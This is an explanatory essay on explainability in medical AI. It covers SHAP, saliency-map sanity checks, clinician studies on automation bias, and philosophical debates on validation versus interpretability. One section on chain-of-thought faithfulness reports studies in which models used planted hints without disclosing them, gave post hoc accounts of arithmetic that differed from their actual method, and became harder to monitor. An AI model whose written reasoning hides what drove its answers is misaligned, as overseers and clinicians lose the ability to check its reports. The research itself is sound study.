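The credits add up to 40, so together with the starting 10% they give exactly the 50% that the model predicted. For any number of findings the rule is

credit for i = sum over all sets S without i of: |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where n is the number of findings, |S| is the number in the set S, and f is the model's output when it has only those findings. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With 30 findings there are more than a billion sets, so programs estimate the credits from a sample.

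Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way to assign credits that has three properties. The credits sum to the model's output, a missing finding gets no credit, and a finding's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the finding adds at least as much as before in every combination of findings.

Most models can't run with a finding left out, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the model's predictions. The credit each finding gets therefore depends on who those patients are. For the same model and prediction, a 75-year-old's age may get a large credit when the comparison is with all adults and almost none when it is with nursing-home residents. The usual shortcut also treats findings as independent, so SHAP may run the model on impossible patients, such as a four-year-old who has smoked for thirty years.

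### What the credits don't tell a doctor

Here is the same model next to another invented one.

| Predicted risk | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 10% | 10% |
| A only | 20% | 35% |
| B only | 10% | 25% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP credit for A | 25 points | 25 points |
| SHAP credit for B | 15 points | 15 points |

In Model 1, B matters only when A is present, while in Model 2 each finding adds a fixed amount. A doctor whose patient has both findings gets the same explanation from either model. Without A, Model 1 would predict 10% and Model 2 would predict 25%, but she can't tell from the credits which prediction applies. Subtracting A's 25 points from 50% gives the right answer for Model 2 but one that is far too high for Model 1.

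*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, for flexible models such as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model behaves, including whether it relies on an irrelevant feature. The theorem does not establish how often they fail in this way. For a well-defined question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler method of running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. In the example, the doctor would delete A from the record and read the new risk.

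Even a correct SHAP explanation describes the model, not the patient's body. A fever may raise the predicted risk of infection by 20 percentage points, but lowering the fever with paracetamol doesn't remove the infection. The contributions SHAP assigns to each input also don't show whether 50% was a good estimate, because SHAP divides up wrong predictions in the same way as right ones.

### Heat maps of networks that have learned nothing

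An explanation of what a model has learned ought to change if someone destroys the learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test several popular methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In another they shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong answers, which gave it no useful ability to classify new pictures.

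Plain slopes and Grad-CAM passed the random-weight test, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and a hybrid called Guided Grad-CAM failed outright, because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. Some other methods fell in between. The outline of a bird was still visible after much of the network had been scrambled, so anyone judging by eye would have thought the explanation sensible, even though the map no longer matched the original on which pixels counted for the answer and which against it.

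Critics of post hoc explanations often cite this result, and Hatherley and colleagues repeat it in their summary of the case against such explanations. It counts only against the methods that failed, not against saliency maps in general. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes even those failures. It argues that the choice of task can distort the comparison, and describes tasks on which guided backpropagation and plain slopes do equally well in a modified version of the check. Passing the check shows only that the map depends on the trained weights, not that the bright area is the reason for the diagnosis.

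### Must an approximation be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post hoc explanation has to be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, it would be a readable model that does the same job, and nobody would need the black box. She adds that if an explanation disagrees with the model a tenth of the time, users can't trust the explanation and so can't trust the model either. She recommends using readable models from the start.

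The first step of this argument is sound, but the second goes too far. Doctors use blood tests that are wrong more than a tenth of the time, because laboratories have measured the error rate and can follow up with a better test. Users of explanations, however, seldom know the error rate or have anything to check the explanations against. LIME's measure of misfit would help a little if suppliers displayed it.

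Rudin's more damaging point is that an explanation can match a model's outputs while describing a different calculation. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary reoffending score that American courts use. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a score that used only those two could produce the same pattern. The formula therefore does not show what COMPAS uses. She says people should call it a summary of the predictions.

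She also shows saliency maps for a photograph of a husky. The map of the evidence that it is a husky looks almost the same as the map of the evidence that it is a flute. Similarly, a bright patch on a saliency map of an X-ray marks a place but doesn't show whether the model treated it as a tumour, a rib or a hospital's stamp.

### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves, or despite evidence against it. Psychologists call this *automation bias* and first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias in radiology. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence,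 but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures can't be applied to clinics, because the suggestions didn't come from a real product, and real products may be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. But they show that a wrong suggestion can mislead even doctors with decades of training.

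If explanations worked as people hope, they would reduce this effect, because doctors could see when a model's reasons were bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Each clinician first assessed two patients alone and then six with help from a model. For three of those six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. One such model, which Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map as an explanation.

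| | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and that difference could easily be chance. The result is discouraging because the maps contained a visible clue to the model's bias. They highlighted irrelevant things, such as the low bone density of older patients, when the diagnosis concerned the lungs. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself.

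In this study, accuracy fell further without heat maps than with them, so the biased model caused the harm and the explanations failed to prevent it. Critics sometimes read more into the result. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), for example, cites the 9.1-point fall among its evidence that the field should move on from explanations to verification.

### Radiologists who gained 4.7 points

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known result in favour of explanations. In the study, 113 radiologists in the United States each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the same AI score, from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heat map added.

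The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. Both groups caught 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the averages imply that specificity rose from about 68% to about 77%. The model by itself caught only 71.4% of the X-rays with lesions, but its balanced accuracy was 82.2%, higher than that of radiologists who saw only its score and slightly lower than that of radiologists with heat maps.

Hatherley and colleagues quote the paper as showing that experts with explanations were more likely to follow the AI when it was right "and more likely to overrule them when they were wrong". Only the first part is true of the radiologists, who followed correct predictions more often with heat maps (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%).

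The second half of the quotation fits another experiment in the same paper, in which factory workers at Siemens inspected pictures of electronic products for defects. Heat maps raised the share of wrong predictions that the workers overruled from 86.4% to 96.9%. The difference between the two jobs probably matters. The workers had a picture of a faultless product beside them, so they could see at once if the map had highlighted a good component. A radiologist who looks at the highlighted area finds a faint grey shape that may or may not be a lesion, and the highlighting makes it look more like one.

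### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments mostly show the pattern seen with the radiologists. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations led people to follow the AI's advice more often, but did not help them tell right advice from wrong. The increase was about the same for both.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. When they disagreed with the model, they switched answers much more often if it gave a supporting citation, whether that meant correcting a mistake or giving up a correct answer.

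| | Accepted correct advice: without → with explanation | Rejected wrong advice: without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, heat map (Senoner and colleagues) | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Radiologists, heat map (Senoner and colleagues) | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| Written explanation (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Physicians, supporting citation (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*) | 34% → 77% | 92% → 35% |

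The last row covers only cases where the physician initially disagreed with the model, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. It also compares answers with and without citation support, and these two groups may differ in other ways.

Following the model more often helps only if the model is right often enough. Suppose heat maps always have the effect they had on the radiologists, raising the rate of correct decisions by 9.7 points when the model is right and lowering it by 6.9 points when the model is wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, heat maps produce about 6 more correct decisions per 100 patients (0.8 × 9.7 − 0.2 × 6.9). In a group of patients for whom the model is right only 30% of the time, they produce about 2 fewer. An average gain can therefore hide a loss for the patients for whom the model is least accurate, and a hospital can't identify those patients from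 the explanations.

Other studies find that explanations have little effect of any kind. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual pattern puzzles with AI help. When the AI was wrong, they got about 34% right after seeing its prediction and the same share after seeing its explanation.

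Some evidence suggests that explanations can help. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports* found that lay readers who had made a mistake sometimes switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation of a prediction that was also wrong, apparently because the explanation made them reconsider. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image they were reading than with ones based on typical examples. It also cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited from explanations but experts did not.

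### A defence of imperfect explanations

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring accept that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, but argue that they are still useful. They are answering critics such as Babic and colleagues, who call these explanations "fool's gold" because they satisfy the user's wish to understand with a plausible rationalisation that gives no understanding.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that people treat each other's explanations in the same way. When a senior doctor explains a diagnosis, she often doesn't describe the mental process that led her to it, yet her colleagues rely on what she says. They see no clear reason to hold a machine's explanation to a higher standard. This is a fair point against anyone who demands perfect fidelity. But a heat map can't answer follow-up questions as a doctor can, and it doesn't come with the years of shared work that teach a doctor's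 colleagues when to doubt her.

They also argue that false descriptions can give real understanding, as idealised models do in science. A doctor needs a functional grasp of the system, meaning the ability to predict how its output would change if the patient's data changed. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved this ability. Bilodeau's theorem doesn't contradict that finding, since a method that can fail in the worst case may work well on ordinary models. But it does mean that somebody has to check whether the method works for the particular model and question. They do this by running the model on changed data, which directly shows how the output changes.

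Another argument is that a doctor can justify a decision by citing the explanation together with facts about the system's reliability, training data and known weak spots. But that justification rests mostly on the facts about reliability. Hatherley and colleagues themselves describe, in a footnote, a manager who turns down a proposal for lack of money when his real reason is fear for his job. Lack of money is a good justification, but it is a poor guide to what he will do next year when the money arrives. An explanation that doesn't reflect the model's actual calculation is likewise a poor guide to what the model will do.

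They say hospitals can reduce automation bias by changing how the AI's advice appears. A system might make doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's, or wait thirty seconds, or consider several recommendations instead of one. These measures make sense whether or not the advice comes with an explanation.

The evidence so far shows that explanations can raise average accuracy in some tasks, but it does not show that they protect patients when the model is wrong. The paper's main example suggests that explanations fail to provide that protection.

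### When the model writes out its reasons

Language models explain themselves in fluent prose, which is more persuasive than a heat map. In *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), three experienced doctors judged diagnoses with and without explanations from a language model. The doctors agreed with the diagnoses significantly more often after reading the explanations, although 5% to 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors.

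A model has no special access to its own calculation when it explains an answer afterwards. Anthropic's researchers showed this with the sum 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku solves by combining a rough estimate with a memorised fact about final digits. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. It had presumably learned to describe sums from texts in which people explain arithmetic, separately from learning to do them.

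A model writes a *chain of thought* before its answer, unlike an explanation given after the fact. Each new word depends on the words already written, so the chain of thought can influence the answer. But it may leave out other things that influenced the answer. A chain of thought is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects what led to the answer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) concludes that it remains unclear whether chains of thought are faithful.

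Researchers test faithfulness by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. Then they ask again after adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint very probably caused the change, since nothing else is different. Some answers change by chance, and researchers can estimate how many by counting switches to options other than the hinted one. They then read the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the hint. If 40 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option and 10 of those 40 chains of thought mention the hint, the score is 25%.

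*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models that used a hint to answer a question mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In most cases, the models used the hint but gave an argument for the answer that didn't mention it. Both models are now old, but newer ones are not necessarily easier to read. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability, the degree to which someone can tell from a model's written reasoning what it is doing, had decreased in GPT-6 Astra.

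The hint test can make models' explanations look less reliable than they are on harder problems, because a model can follow a hint without writing out any reasoning. *The AI Black Box* (2025), a commentary from Massachusetts General Hospital, distinguishes problems so complex that a model has to write out the steps to solve them from easy ones, where it explains itself only because it was trained to. In a puzzling case with many test results, the chain of thought probably carries much of the reasoning. For an obvious abnormality on an X-ray, the model could reach the same answer without it, so the explanation is much less reliable as evidence.

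Some of the influences that matter most in medicine are more like hints than long calculations. A referral letter may say "suspected pneumonia", or the record may include the patient's insurance status. MGH warns that a model could give clinically reasonable explanations for every patient while its recommendations, taken together, vary with insurance or postcode. Reading individual chains of thought would not reveal this pattern. A hospital could detect such influences by running the model on the same records with the postcode changed, or with the referring doctor's guess removed, and counting how often the answer changes.

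## Does trust in a model require an explanation, or is proven performance enough?

A hospital can learn how a model behaves by testing it on altered records, without knowing how it works internally. Some philosophers think that enough evidence of this kind is all a doctor needs to trust the model. Others think that the doctor or the patient also needs reasons for the model's outputs.

### Trust, reliance and warrant

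To rely on something is to act as though it will work. People rely on a lift when they step into it, even if they are nervous. A doctor can likewise rely on a model because hospital policy requires it, while doubting half of its answers. To trust the model, she must also believe that it will do what she is counting on it to do, knowing that a patient could be hurt if she is wrong.

Trust is *warranted* if it rests on evidence that the model will do what the doctor trusts it to do in a particular use. A doctor who believes a model because it writes confidently doesn't have warranted trust, even if the model is excellent, because she would have believed a bad model just as readily. The evidence also has to apply to that use. A long record of reading adults' chest X-rays correctly is good evidence that a model will read the next adult's correctly, but poor evidence that it can read a child's.

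Distrust also needs to be justified. A doctor who stops using a well-tested model after seeing it make one mistake may harm as many patients as a colleague who accepts all its output.

### What a profile is worth

Knowing which cases a model handles well matters a great deal. Suppose 80% of cases are type A and 20% are type B, which might be cases involving children or X-rays from an old machine. A clinician diagnoses 85% of each type correctly, while a model diagnoses 95% of type A cases correctly but only 60% of type B.

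| Policy | Right in type A | Right in type B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the model | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Always follow the model | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Follow it only for type A | 95% | 85% | 93% |
| Follow it only for type B | 85% | 60% | 80% |

Each overall figure weights the two types by how common they are, so always following the model gives 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88. A company could truthfully advertise this model as more accurate than doctors. A hospital that knew only the 88% figure would follow the model in every case and gain 3 points, when it could have gained 8. A hospital that mixed up which type the model handles well would do worse than if it had never bought the model.

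The 88% also depends on the mix of patients. In a clinic where more than about 29% of cases are type B, a clinician who always followed the model would do worse than one who ignored it. Following it only for type A cases would still help.

The profile is useful in a single case too. Suppose the diagnosis is a yes or a no, and the clinician and the model make their mistakes independently. When they disagree about a type A patient, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the model is

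0.95 × 0.15 ÷ (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85) = 77%

When the clinician and the model disagree about a type B patient, the chance that the model is right is 21%. If she can't tell which type the patient belongs to, the chance is 56%, little better than a coin toss. So a clinician with the profile knows when to defer to the model, even though she doesn't know how it works. She still doesn't know which type A disagreements are among the 23% where she is right. An explanation might help her find them, if it were accurate and she could judge it.

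### London's case for putting validation first

The best-known defence of relying on performance comes from the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that critics of black boxes hold AI to a standard that medicine doesn't meet. These critics expect experts to justify their recommendations from knowledge of causes. Structural engineers can do this because they know the loads, materials and tolerances well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand before anyone builds it. Doctors seldom know that much about the body. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century because experience and trials show that it works, though it is still uncertain why.

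London adds that relying on convincing explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic breast operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that this was false. Many people also expected high doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene early because, among participants at high risk of lung cancer, those who took it had more cancer and more deaths than those who didn't. In both cases, only a trial could show that the explanation was wrong.

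He concludes that careful testing should come before explanation. If the opaque model is more accurate, choosing a simpler one means missing diagnoses that the hospital could have made. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, quote his charge that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice", but dispute it. They also cite a study of citizens' juries, whose members were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

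London wants regulators to restrict a model to the tasks for which someone has validated it, just as they license a drug for particular conditions. A high accuracy score would not be enough to justify every use. He also wants developers to look for the conditions in which the model fails, compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep auditing it afterwards. In effect, he is asking for a profile of the model's capabilities and limitations.

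Prince and Savulescu (2025) argue in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* that medicine includes some things no expert can explain, such as paracetamol. They are answering the objection that somebody can explain an MRI scanner, even if the doctor using it can't, whereas nobody can explain a black box.

The comparison with lithium has a more serious weakness. Lithium is the same element in every hospital, so a trial in one city is evidence about patients in another. A model's performance can change with the scanner or the way staff fill in records, and the supplier may replace the model next month. Theunissen and Browning (2022) add in *Putting explainable AI in context* that many models learn correlations without distinguishing which ones are spurious. These differences are reasons to test a model in more places and more often than a drug. They would weaken London's argument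 only if an explanation could replace those tests.

### The pneumonia and asthma case

Both sides cite a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2015. A neural network predicted deaths among patients with pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than everyone else. This looked plainly wrong to doctors, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

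The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

Suppose that 5% of the asthma patients die with intensive care, that 20% would die without it, and that 10% of other patients die. The hospital's records show only the 5% and 10% death rates, so a network trained on them learns that asthma patients are at lower risk. It will pass any test on further records from the same hospital, because those records show the same pattern. If the hospital then uses the network to decide who can go home, it will send the asthma patients home first, and their death rate will rise towards 20%.

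Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that people could read, in which they could adjust the weight given to asthma by hand. London would instead work out which decisions a set of data can support, validate the model for those decisions, and restrict it to them. The network correctly predicted how likely a patient was to die given the care that such patients usually receive, and a hospital could use that prediction to find people who do badly despite standard care. But the records didn't describe treatment in enough detail to predict how likely a patient is to die without that care. Adjusting the weight for asthma would leave the same problem for every other condition that changes how doctors treat a patient.

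Theunissen and Browning agree that the network was accurate but doubt that a post hoc explanation would have helped. It would have correctly listed asthma as the main reason for the low predicted risk, but it wouldn't have mentioned intensive care, because aggressive treatment was not recorded as a single item in the data. The doctors needed someone to tell them that the predictions assumed the usual care.

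That seems to underrate what a readable model can do. A line showing that asthma lowers the risk prompts a doctor to ask about the pattern, which the line itself doesn't explain, and someone who knows the hospital can then answer. Without that prompt, the network would have passed a test on old records, and the mistake would have come to light only when somebody counted deaths. So London is right that the hospital had to validate the decision as well as the prediction, but Caruana's readable model lets people discover that the two differ before any patient is sent home.

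### Reliability as a reason to believe

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) connect trust based on performance with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. For example, people had good reason to trust their eyes before anyone understood how the retina works.

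*Computational reliabilism* applies this idea to algorithms. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the program is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. A run of correct doses isn't proof of reliability, because a bad program can be lucky. The difference lies in what to expect next:

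P(next results trustworthy | reliable program) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable program that has been lucky so far)

Durán and Jongsma use four indicators to distinguish reliability from luck, none of which requires seeing inside the program. Durán and Nico Formanek had proposed them for computer simulations. The first is verification and validation, which means comparing the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or is a by-product of a simplification. The other two are the history of successes and failures with similar programs, and expert judgement.

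Durán and Jongsma also argue that adding an explanation only moves the problem. If a second program produces a heat map to explain the first, the doctor has to know whether the second program is right, and it may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against accepting heat maps on sight. But no further explanation is needed once someone has measured how well the heat map predicts the model's behaviour, and the argument doesn't apply to a model that people can read directly. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency. They say in their summary that computational reliabilism doesn't require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

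Critics of reliabilism point to a deeper difficulty, which they call the generality problem. Any single result belongs to many classes, and a process can be reliable for some of them and not for others. In the example above, the model is right for 88% of all patients but 60% of type B patients, and the 60% is the figure that matters to a type B patient. Reliability therefore justifies trust only if someone has measured it for the right class, and an overall score doesn't identify that class.

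Durán and Jongsma also argue that a justified belief in an algorithm's result doesn't by itself justify acting on it. In their example, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first. Neither better evidence of the algorithm's reliability nor an explanation of how it reached its result would settle their disagreement.

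### Would a readable model do as well?

London's "lethal prejudice" applies only if the opaque model is more accurate, and Cynthia Rudin thinks it often isn't. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard report that she calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for data whose entries are already meaningful, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. Readable models can even be more accurate, because people can see what went wrong and prepare the data better. She would forbid black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless someone has shown that no readable model is as accurate.

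Rudin's main example is again COMPAS, the proprietary reoffending score. It may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. She compares it with a short list of rules that a computer found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is

- male and aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

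The rules predict no arrest for everyone else, and they were about as accurate as COMPAS. A judge can apply them without a computer, and a defendant's lawyer can object that they penalise a 19-year-old for his age.

The comparison shows that courts gain little or no accuracy from the secrecy of COMPAS. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, since COMPAS is a black box mainly because it is secret. It also does not show whether either method is accurate enough to influence a decision about someone's liberty.

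Interpretable models are harder to build for images, since a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin and Joanna Radin cite several studies in which researchers made image networks more interpretable without losing much accuracy, and suggest that an interpretable model may always be possible if people try. That suggestion is still a conjecture, and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard leave the question open.

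There is much less reason to expect an interpretable alternative to a language model. The infection score works because a person chose two factors and decided what each one meant. A language model can accept and produce any text, so nobody can list its factors in advance. No short set of rules can summarise a patient's history or answer a follow-up question. In *When is it safe to introduce an AI system into healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2026) think that interpretable alternatives to language models may be impossible.

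Rudin's rule is still useful to a hospital that is considering a language model, because many tasks don't need one. If the task is to estimate the risk of readmission from 20 items on a form, a readable score may do just as well, and it takes little effort to try. Some tasks can also be divided between a language model and a readable score. The model could extract a few facts from a doctor's notes, such as whether the patient has a fever, and the score could use them to estimate the risk. The extraction would remain opaque, but a nurse could check each fact against the notes in seconds.

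### From an accurate model to a healthier patient

Patients may not do better with the opaque model, even if it is more accurate. Joshua Hatherley, who later co-wrote the defence of post hoc explanations described earlier, made this argument in 2022 with Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard. They point out that a diagnosis helps a patient only through what people do with it, and that people respond differently to advice from a model than to advice from a colleague. One common response is *algorithm aversion*, in which people keep rejecting an algorithm's advice when it would have improved their decisions. It is most common among experts, among people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and where the algorithm seems opaque.

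Suppose a black box is right in 92% of cases, but doctors follow it only half the time and otherwise use their own judgement, which is right in 85%. They will be right in 0.5 × 92 + 0.5 × 85 = 88.5% of cases. If a readable model is right in only 90% but doctors follow it nine times out of ten, they will be right in 89.5%. The less accurate model gives the better result. (This assumes that doctors are no more likely to follow a model when it is right.)

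Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard also note that accuracy isn't always what doctors want most. Some pathologists in a study by Carrie Cai and colleagues didn't need an AI tool to be very accurate, because they wanted it only to point them to suspicious areas of an image, which they would then judge for themselves.

This refutes the idea that the more accurate model must be the better choice. It doesn't establish how often a readable model would be the better choice, and the paper presents no trial in which patients did better with one. Hospitals have other ways to overcome unjustified aversion, such as training doctors with the model on cases whose answers are known. Making advice more acceptable also carries a risk. In most of the experiments described earlier, explanations led people to follow the model more often whether it was right or wrong. A trial that compares patient outcomes under two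 models could settle much of the disagreement between London and his critics.

### Advice that a doctor can argue with

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, ask what doctors gain from seeing a model's reasons. In their example, a doctor intends to give treatment X, but a model recommends Y, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this and learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to carry a genetic risk she had overlooked. She changes her mind, and will remember the risk with future patients. In another case, she might know that ethnicity is irrelevant and so catch a good model making a rare mistake.

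With a black box, she sees only that it recommends Y. If she stays with X, she overrides a system that is usually more accurate than she is. If she switches to Y, she abandons her judgement without learning what was wrong with it, which Lim and colleagues regard as a loss of integrity.

A good profile makes this dilemma easier. A doctor who knows that the model is right in 77% of disagreements about patients like this one has a reason to defer to it, much as she does when a laboratory test contradicts her first impression. But she learns nothing about the disease from that figure. Lim and colleagues cite a model of cardiac arrest that linked patients' outcomes to creatinine, a substance in the blood that reflects how well the kidneys work. Researchers then used creatinine in a new score for deciding which patients should receive a form of life support. They could not have done this knowing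 only the model's accuracy.

Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is narrow. It covers only readable models and explanations that closely match a model, and they accept that the best black boxes may have no such explanations. They also say that accuracy can outweigh the benefit they describe. Because heat maps only approximate a model's reasoning, the disappointing experiments with them don't refute the argument, but for many products, hospitals can get only approximate explanations.

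Even a faithful explanation may give a doctor or patient no grounds to question the model's recommendation. In an example from Muralidharan and colleagues, a patient learns that a model recommended palliative care over chemotherapy largely because he plays badminton. He can't tell whether badminton indicates something that affects his prognosis or is a coincidence in the training data. Lim and colleagues reply that designers should make the relevance of each reason clear and that hospitals should train doctors to question explanations. That would help if the designers knew why badminton mattered, but with an opaque model they may not.

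### What do patients deserve to hear?

Muralidharan and colleagues distinguish between an explanation, which describes how a decision was reached, and a justification, which gives good grounds for it. A patient might need only the justification. Prince and Savulescu illustrate this with a black box that predicts a 70% chance that a middle-aged woman will have a heart attack within three months and recommends beta blockers. Her doctor can't explain the prediction, but can point to the woman's jaw pain, swollen ankles and wheezing to show why the advice makes medical sense. The woman weighs the advice against her own priorities and agrees to take the drug.

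This procedure is easy to abuse, because a doctor who looks for symptoms that support a recommendation can nearly always find some. Lim and colleagues compare a language model designed to supply justifications to a clever speaker whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions, including the bad ones. Requiring a justification protects the patient only if the doctor sometimes can't find one and rejects the advice. A hospital could count how often doctors reject advice for this reason, and check whether they do so more often when the model turns out to be wrong.

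*Coming to Terms with the Black Box Problem* (2021), a reply to London, accepts that validation is necessary but holds that medicine also depends on accountability. Patients trust doctors partly because they expect someone to answer for what happens, it argues, so hospitals should not use systems that leave nobody answerable. Durán and Jongsma don't think opacity removes accountability. Doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners they couldn't explain, because they understand the scanners well enough to be in control of them.

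That reply works only if doctors know a model's limits. It is fair to blame a doctor who follows the model for a type B patient if someone had told her about its limits with such patients. If the supplier never tested the model on them, or didn't share the result, someone else is to blame. Accountability therefore depends more on a profile of what the model does well and badly than on an explanation of how it works.

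Patients may also want a say in whether a model is used in their care. *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* argues that they should have one, because deciding on accuracy alone would continue medicine's old paternalism with a machine in place of the doctor.

Theunissen and Browning describe a patient, a friend of one of them, who had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy when her doctors told her that, according to an AI system, another round would make the cancer much less likely to return. The doctors pressed her to accept, but they couldn't tell her how the system was trained, which cancers it was most reliable for, what it based its estimate on or when anyone had last evaluated it.

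Most of what she wanted to know concerned the human decisions behind the system and why doctors should rely on it in their own practice, rather than its internal calculation. Theunissen and Browning call an account of these things an *institutional explanation*. It covers what the designers were trying to achieve, what they assumed, how they worked with doctors, how they measured accuracy, and how they will monitor the system once in use. Theunissen and Browning compare accuracy scores to the consent form a patient signs before surgery. The form reassures the patient because she already trusts the surgeon's years of training and supervision, and it would do little for someone who didn't.

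An institutional explanation overlaps with a profile but also includes value judgements, such as how many false alarms to accept for each cancer the system catches, or whether to rank treatments by how long patients live or by how much they suffer. A patient who cares more about the quality of her remaining months than how many she has needs to know which ranking her doctor is looking at. The proposal's weakness is that the institution explains itself. A company can describe careful procedures in detail whether or not they work, so its explanation is only as reliable as the tests and audits behind it.

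### If the profile itself is uncertain

So far the model's accuracy for each type of patient has been a known number. Hospitals rarely have that luxury. Return to the model that is right in 95% of type A cases, and suppose that the hospital has just bought a new scanner, which may have reduced this to 70%. The clinician is right in 85%. If p is the probability that the scanner has caused this harm, the expected gain from following the model for type A patients is

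10 × (1 − p) − 15 × p = 10 − 25p percentage points

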